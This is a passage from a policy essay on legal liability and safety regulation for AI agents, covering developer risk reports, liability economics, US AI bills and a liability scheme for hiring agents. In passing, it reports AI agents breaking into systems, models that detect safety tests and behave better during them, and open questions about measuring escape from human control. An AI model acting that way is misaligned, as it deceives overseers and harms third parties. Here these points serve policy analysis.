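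That evidence can also be limited. In August, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment (their tendency to pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which also notes that the company overlooked a gap in one of its misuse filters for eleven months. Anthropic gave the earlier rating before it discovered the Opus 4.6 break-in.

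Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited abilities stops holding as models improve, so one based on good safeguards might last longer.

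The review was a modest check, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator or journalist who had read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

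Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR later used extensive private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

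A law could solve the problem of secrecy by giving inspectors the unredacted documents, but inspectors would still need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught the model to pass the tests. An inspector can confirm that a developer isolated a test or kept its logs, but neither the inspector nor the developer yet knows how to measure whether those steps reduce the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05% or leave it unchanged.

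## Rules that combine liability with required processes

Economists long treated safety standards and liability as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run, but legislators often use both. An American drug company must test a medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue if it injures them. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a reason for using both. A firm that could be sued for negligence rarely knows how much care a court will demand, so it may take the wrong amount, and a safety standard can correct that.

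### When a standard corrects uncertain liability

In their model, a firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

C(x) + A(x)R(x)

where C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm, and R is the chance that a court will decide x was too little. Uncertainty has two opposite effects. A little extra care may win the case, which encourages the firm to overspend. But a careless firm may also win, which encourages it to underspend. An earlier version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) proves that firms underspend if the uncertainty is large enough, if extra care is expensive enough, or if they expect courts to be lenient enough. If courts are fairly predictable, firms tend to overspend.

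Suppose the company whose agent pays suppliers can check everything the agent does or only its largest payments.

| Safeguard | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance that a court finds the company careless | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.0m | $2.0m | 50% | $1.00m |
| Partial check | $0.5m | $1.2m | $1.7m | 45% | $1.04m |
| Full check | $1.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m | 40% | $1.20m |

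These courts are so unpredictable that care barely improves the company's chances, so the company buys no safeguard. If the law requires the partial check, the company in the model stops considering the 50% of cases in which a court would not have required any safeguard. In the other 50%, courts demand more than the partial check nine times in ten and more than the full check eight times in ten. The company's expected cost becomes $1.58 million with the partial check and $1.40 million with the full one, so it buys the full check, although the law required only half as much spending. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator should set the standard lower when liability also applies.

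That conclusion depends on how the standard affects lenient courts. A judge who would have accepted no safeguard might well accept the legal minimum. If so, the chances stay at 45% and 40%, the company stops at the partial check, and the regulator has to require the full check to get it. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the argument by adding one mild premise. The finding that a standard can correct too little care seems more reliable than the advice to set the standard low.

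Liability and required processes duplicate each other when liability already works. Suppose courts are predictable, and a second reviewer would cost $100,000, prevent only $50,000 of harm, and cut the company's chance of losing in court from 30% to 5%. The company would hire the reviewer because its expected cost would fall from $1.15 million to about $1.12 million. Since the company is already too careful, a standard would add paperwork at best. A standard is also redundant for a company that is strictly liable, certain to face a claim and able to pay, because it already has the right incentives.

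Few firms with AI agents are in that position. Courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care with an agent involves, and some deployers could not pay for a serious accident. Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally worthwhile because some firms could not pay for the harm they cause. The required standard makes firms that could not pay, or might escape suit, take some care, while liability gives firms that could do unusually large harm a reason to do more than the standard requires. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports using both when money cannot fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury.

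### Four ways to connect them

The effect of a combined system depends on how compliance with the process rule changes the lawsuit.

| Connection | What the firm must do | What it gains or risks | How firms can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance as a full safe harbour | Complete set steps or earn a certificate | Owes no damages | Choose a lenient certifier and stop improving after passing |
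| Compliance as a presumption of care | Complete set steps | The claimant must prove that it was careless anyway | Complete the steps on paper and withhold evidence that they failed |
| Breach as proof of fault | Follow a safety rule | A breach that caused the harm proves carelessness | Lobby for rules too vague to break |
| Required logs and incident reports | Record what the agent does and report failures | Claims against it become easier to prove | Record little, or define "incident" narrowly |

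A safe harbour gives firms the strongest reason to seek certification. SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have let private organisations chartered by the state's attorney general certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) warns that certifiers need customers and might compete by being lenient. The attorney general might lack the expertise to notice, and an audit could be out of date within weeks.

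Even an honest certifier could leave too much risk in place. If the partial check were enough for a certificate, the company would spend $0.5 million and owe nothing after an accident. It would have no financial reason to spend another $0.5 million on the full check, even though it would prevent a further $0.7 million of harm.

A narrower liability shield would do less damage. The federal RISE Act, also proposed in 2025, would protect developers only if they published detailed documentation and a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using the system. The professional would be responsible for the system's errors. That is reasonable for a tool whose advice the professional reads, but harsh for an agent that takes hundreds of steps the professional never sees. Haykel also suggests capping damages, or giving developers immunity only from claims by customers who chose the product.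 The second option seems better for agents, because a rejected applicant or the owner of a hacked server never agreed to the risk.

Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaced before it took effect, would have given compliant firms a presumption of care against the attorney general. Such a presumption does not bar a claim, so a firm that knows of a fault still has a reason to fix it, provided that claimants could find out about it. The presumption should therefore be available only to firms that disclose their test results. A vendor in Workday's position could then keep its bias tests privileged or use them to show that it was careful, but not both.

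American courts have long treated some breaches of safety law as proof of fault. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself, though the missing lights still had to have contributed to the collision. Similarly, if a law required human approval for payments above $10,000 and a company's agent paid a forged $50,000 invoice without it, the breach would prove the company's carelessness. Being late with a risk assessment would not be evidence of fault for that payment. Haykel would extend the idea beyond statutes through a rebuttable presumption that a developer is liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and this caused the injury. The proposal will be hard to apply until developers agree on what best practice is.

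Treating a breach of a required process as proof of fault fits the economic argument best, because the rule sets a minimum and a firm that meets it can still be held liable. The main danger is that claimants will search for technical breaches instead of the real causes of harm.

Logs and reports can make a company more careful even if no rule requires specific safeguards. In Shavell's model, a company with ample assets but only a 30% chance of being held liable would not buy the $1 million check. If better records raised that chance to 70%, the check would save $1.05 million and the company would buy it.

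Records can also help a firm's opponents. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring obliges a firm to act and takes away the claim of ignorance that a firm could plausibly make if it monitored little. If a bank finds bias because its financial regulator told it to look, the finding could also reveal breaches of the AI Act and data protection law. Reed and colleagues expect firms to prefer ignorance, so a missing record has to leave a firm worse off than a damaging one would. The EU's product liability directive applies this principle by presuming that a product is defective when a firm disobeys a disclosure order.

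### Whether outcome duties stay strict

Strict duties may become less strict when officials enforce them. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues found that guidance softens outcome duties towards "due diligence" in UK financial services regulation and data protection law. Regulators' enforcement policies state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to correct the failure going forward. The UK's data protection regulator also promises credit to firms that report themselves and can demonstrate good controls.

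This finding is based on published policies and legal analysis, not on a count of how often regulators reduced penalties. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the research, although the researchers take responsibility for its conclusions. Their examples suggest that regulators soften the penalty more than the finding of responsibility. Data protection authorities in four countries, for example, refused to attribute Clearview AI's scraping of more than three billion facial images to the algorithm.

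Liability can also be applied more leniently, but courts have less freedom to do this than regulators. A regulator can decide not to fine a well-run firm, but a judge who finds a company liable cannot deny the victim compensation on the grounds that the company had good controls. If a driver carelessly injures someone on the job, the employer has to pay damages, however good the driver's training was.

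The legal test itself can soften liability for outcomes. Under disparate-impact law, an employer's liability for unequal results depends on whether it had a good reason for them. Under American law, liability for a defective design usually depends on whether a safer design was reasonable. Courts can also add a defence based on process. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the US Supreme Court held employers liable for harassment by supervisors but allowed a defence if the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the victim unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure or avoid the harm. The defence is unavailable if the harassment ended in a firing or demotion. Boca Raton lost, partly because it had never given its harassment policy to its beach staff.

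A court could develop a similar defence for agents, perhaps excluding serious decisions such as rejecting an applicant. Outcome liability is therefore likely to stay strict only where courts consider just whether the harm happened and who is liable for it. If they must also consider whether the harm was justified, evidence about process will decide many cases.

### How the federal bills mix the two

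Four bills in Congress illustrate different mixtures. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Form | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from September 2025 | Product-liability claims against developers |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, since revised | Evaluations and a federal power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Federal approval before an advanced model's release |
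| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions |

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, relies most on liability. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would mainly be liable if they substantially modified or misused a system. American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, and the bill would overcome that, but it would still be difficult to identify a defect in an agent.

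According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the other three bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in controlling releases, although Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

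A licensing system can replace liability or leave it in place, depending on how the statute is worded. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's state-law claims over its safety, because the medical device statute has a clause that overrides differing state requirements. The prescription drug statute has no such clause, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a patient who had lost an arm keep her damages even though the regulator had approved the drug's label. If Congress wants liability to apply alongside AI licences, it should say so in the statute.

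The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches most directly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a November release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could help a company in Hugging Face's position, which would not have to prove that OpenAI knew its agents would break in, but much would depend on whether the final text covers purely financial losses. The provision would do less for an applicant rejected by an employer's agent, because it applies to developers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

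None of these bills would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier in the year. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte in June, would have required published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft under negotiation in September included a duty of care, a power to block models and a provision overriding state AI laws. State law matters especially for agents used in hiring, because the newer federal bills concentrate on advanced models and several states regulate how employers use AI.

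Passage of the AI bills now before Congress is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Which approach should lead

The case for relying mainly on liability is that nobody can list the right precautions for a system that chooses its own steps. Reed and colleagues criticise the AI Act for requiring steps that do not suit some systems and for missing risks that nobody anticipated. British regulators were still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI in July. A duty to pay damages does not depend on a list of precautions, and it also compensates the victim.

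Herbosch argues that existing law needs adjustment more than replacement. Developers can usually prevent faults most cheaply and can spread the cost through their prices. Poor training data could count as a manufacturing defect, which carries strict liability. Users who understood an agent's risks and ignored them would be liable for negligence.

But victims often can't prove their claims or collect damages. The five algorithm cases outside *Mobley* produced less than $5 million in total. People harmed by their own agents may also recover less, or nothing, if they share the fault, depending on the state. Suppose an agent wastes $10,000 after its owner carelessly gives it access to a bank account, and a court finds the owner and the developer equally at fault. By Haykel's count, the owner would recover $5,000 in 35 states. The owner would recover nothing in ten other states, or in the five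 jurisdictions that bar recovery by anyone even slightly at fault.

Supporters of liability can answer that legislatures could change these rules, for example by making developers disprove fault when evidence is missing. But courts can only use evidence that exists, so even a system built on liability needs some compulsory records.

The case for relying mainly on process rules is stronger where money cannot repair the harm or nobody would notice it. A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged Senate leaders to have government set binding safety standards and require independent audits, in a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The coalition argues that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. A standard can also restrain a firm that damages cannot because it has no assets.

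Critics reply that the government may require the wrong steps. New York's bias audits measured results at a cut-off employers rarely use, and an agent can detect a safety test and behave better during it. Supporters can answer that a jury deciding what care was reasonable also has to know which precautions work. This is a good answer to advocates of negligence, but not to advocates of strict liability, because under strict liability the firm decides which precautions to take and pays for the harm if it is wrong.

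Separating the required steps by how much is known about them resolves part of the disagreement. Lawmakers can require logs, incident reports or an isolated network for hacking tests without predicting how an agent will fail. They would find it much harder to determine which training method or monitor makes an agent safe enough. A law could require the first group of steps and leave the choice of training methods and monitors to firms, which would have to pay if they chose badly, except where the possible harm is too large for any firm to pay for.

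### A design for a hiring agent

Hiring agents are one example of how such a division could work. The rules would cover any agent that finds, ranks or rejects candidates, even if a recruiter formally approves its choices. All the agent's work on one type of job over a year would count as one practice, so an employer could not dismiss statistical evidence by arguing that the agent's method changed often.

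| Party | Records it must keep | What it must prove in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Every version it supplied, and the faults it knew about | That it told its customers about relevant known faults |
| Supplier of the hiring agent | Bias tests for each version, and a log of the agent's actions, including the people it found and passed over | That its default settings did not cause the disparity |
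| Employer | Its instructions, settings and final decisions, and how the people it hired performed | That the selection method was related to the job, and that it had looked for a fairer one |
| Independent data holder | The age, race and sex of applicants who volunteer them, kept apart from the agent | Nothing, because it is not a defendant |
| Applicant | None | That a significant disparity exists |

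The firms would keep these records for four years, as California already requires of employers that use automated decisions. The supplier would repeat its bias tests whenever it changed the model, and the employer would do so whenever it changed the agent's instructions or permissions. Each rejected applicant would receive the agent's name, its version, and the pass rate for each group.

In the warehouse example, the agent put forward 10% of 2,000 men and 5% of 2,000 women. The gap is about six standard errors and the impact ratio is 0.5, so a rejected woman could establish a disparity from the notice and the data holder's figures, without a dispute over privileged tests. The employer would then have to justify the method. Suppose the log shows that, to meet the employer's Friday deadline, the agent dropped candidates who were slow to reply. The employer would lose unless it could justify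 that rule.

The employer would compensate the applicants first and could then claim a share from the supplier. To calculate that share, an expert would run the agent repeatedly on the same candidates without the Friday deadline. If it passed 10% of the men and 8% of the women on average, the default settings would account for two points of the five-point gap and the employer's instruction for the other three. The supplier would then pay 40% of the damages and the employer 60%. The applicants would not have to wait for this calculation, and they would still be paid if the supplier were bankrupt.

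If the supplier had failed to log the people its agent passed over, the court would presume that its default settings had caused the whole gap. The supplier could rebut this with other evidence. The presumption would sometimes punish a firm that had lost its records innocently, but without it, applicants would suffer for a failure they could not prevent.

An employer that met every duty would avoid a regulator's fine but would still owe applicants compensation for unjustified harm, so it would have a reason to act on its test results as well as file them. The design sets no target ratio, so an employer could keep a disparity if it had a good reason for it, which reduces the pressure to balance results by sex or race.

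People whom a searching agent finds but never contacts would still be hard to protect. They would receive no notice, and few would have given their details to the data holder. A regulator would have to sample the suppliers' logs and estimate those people's ages and sex.
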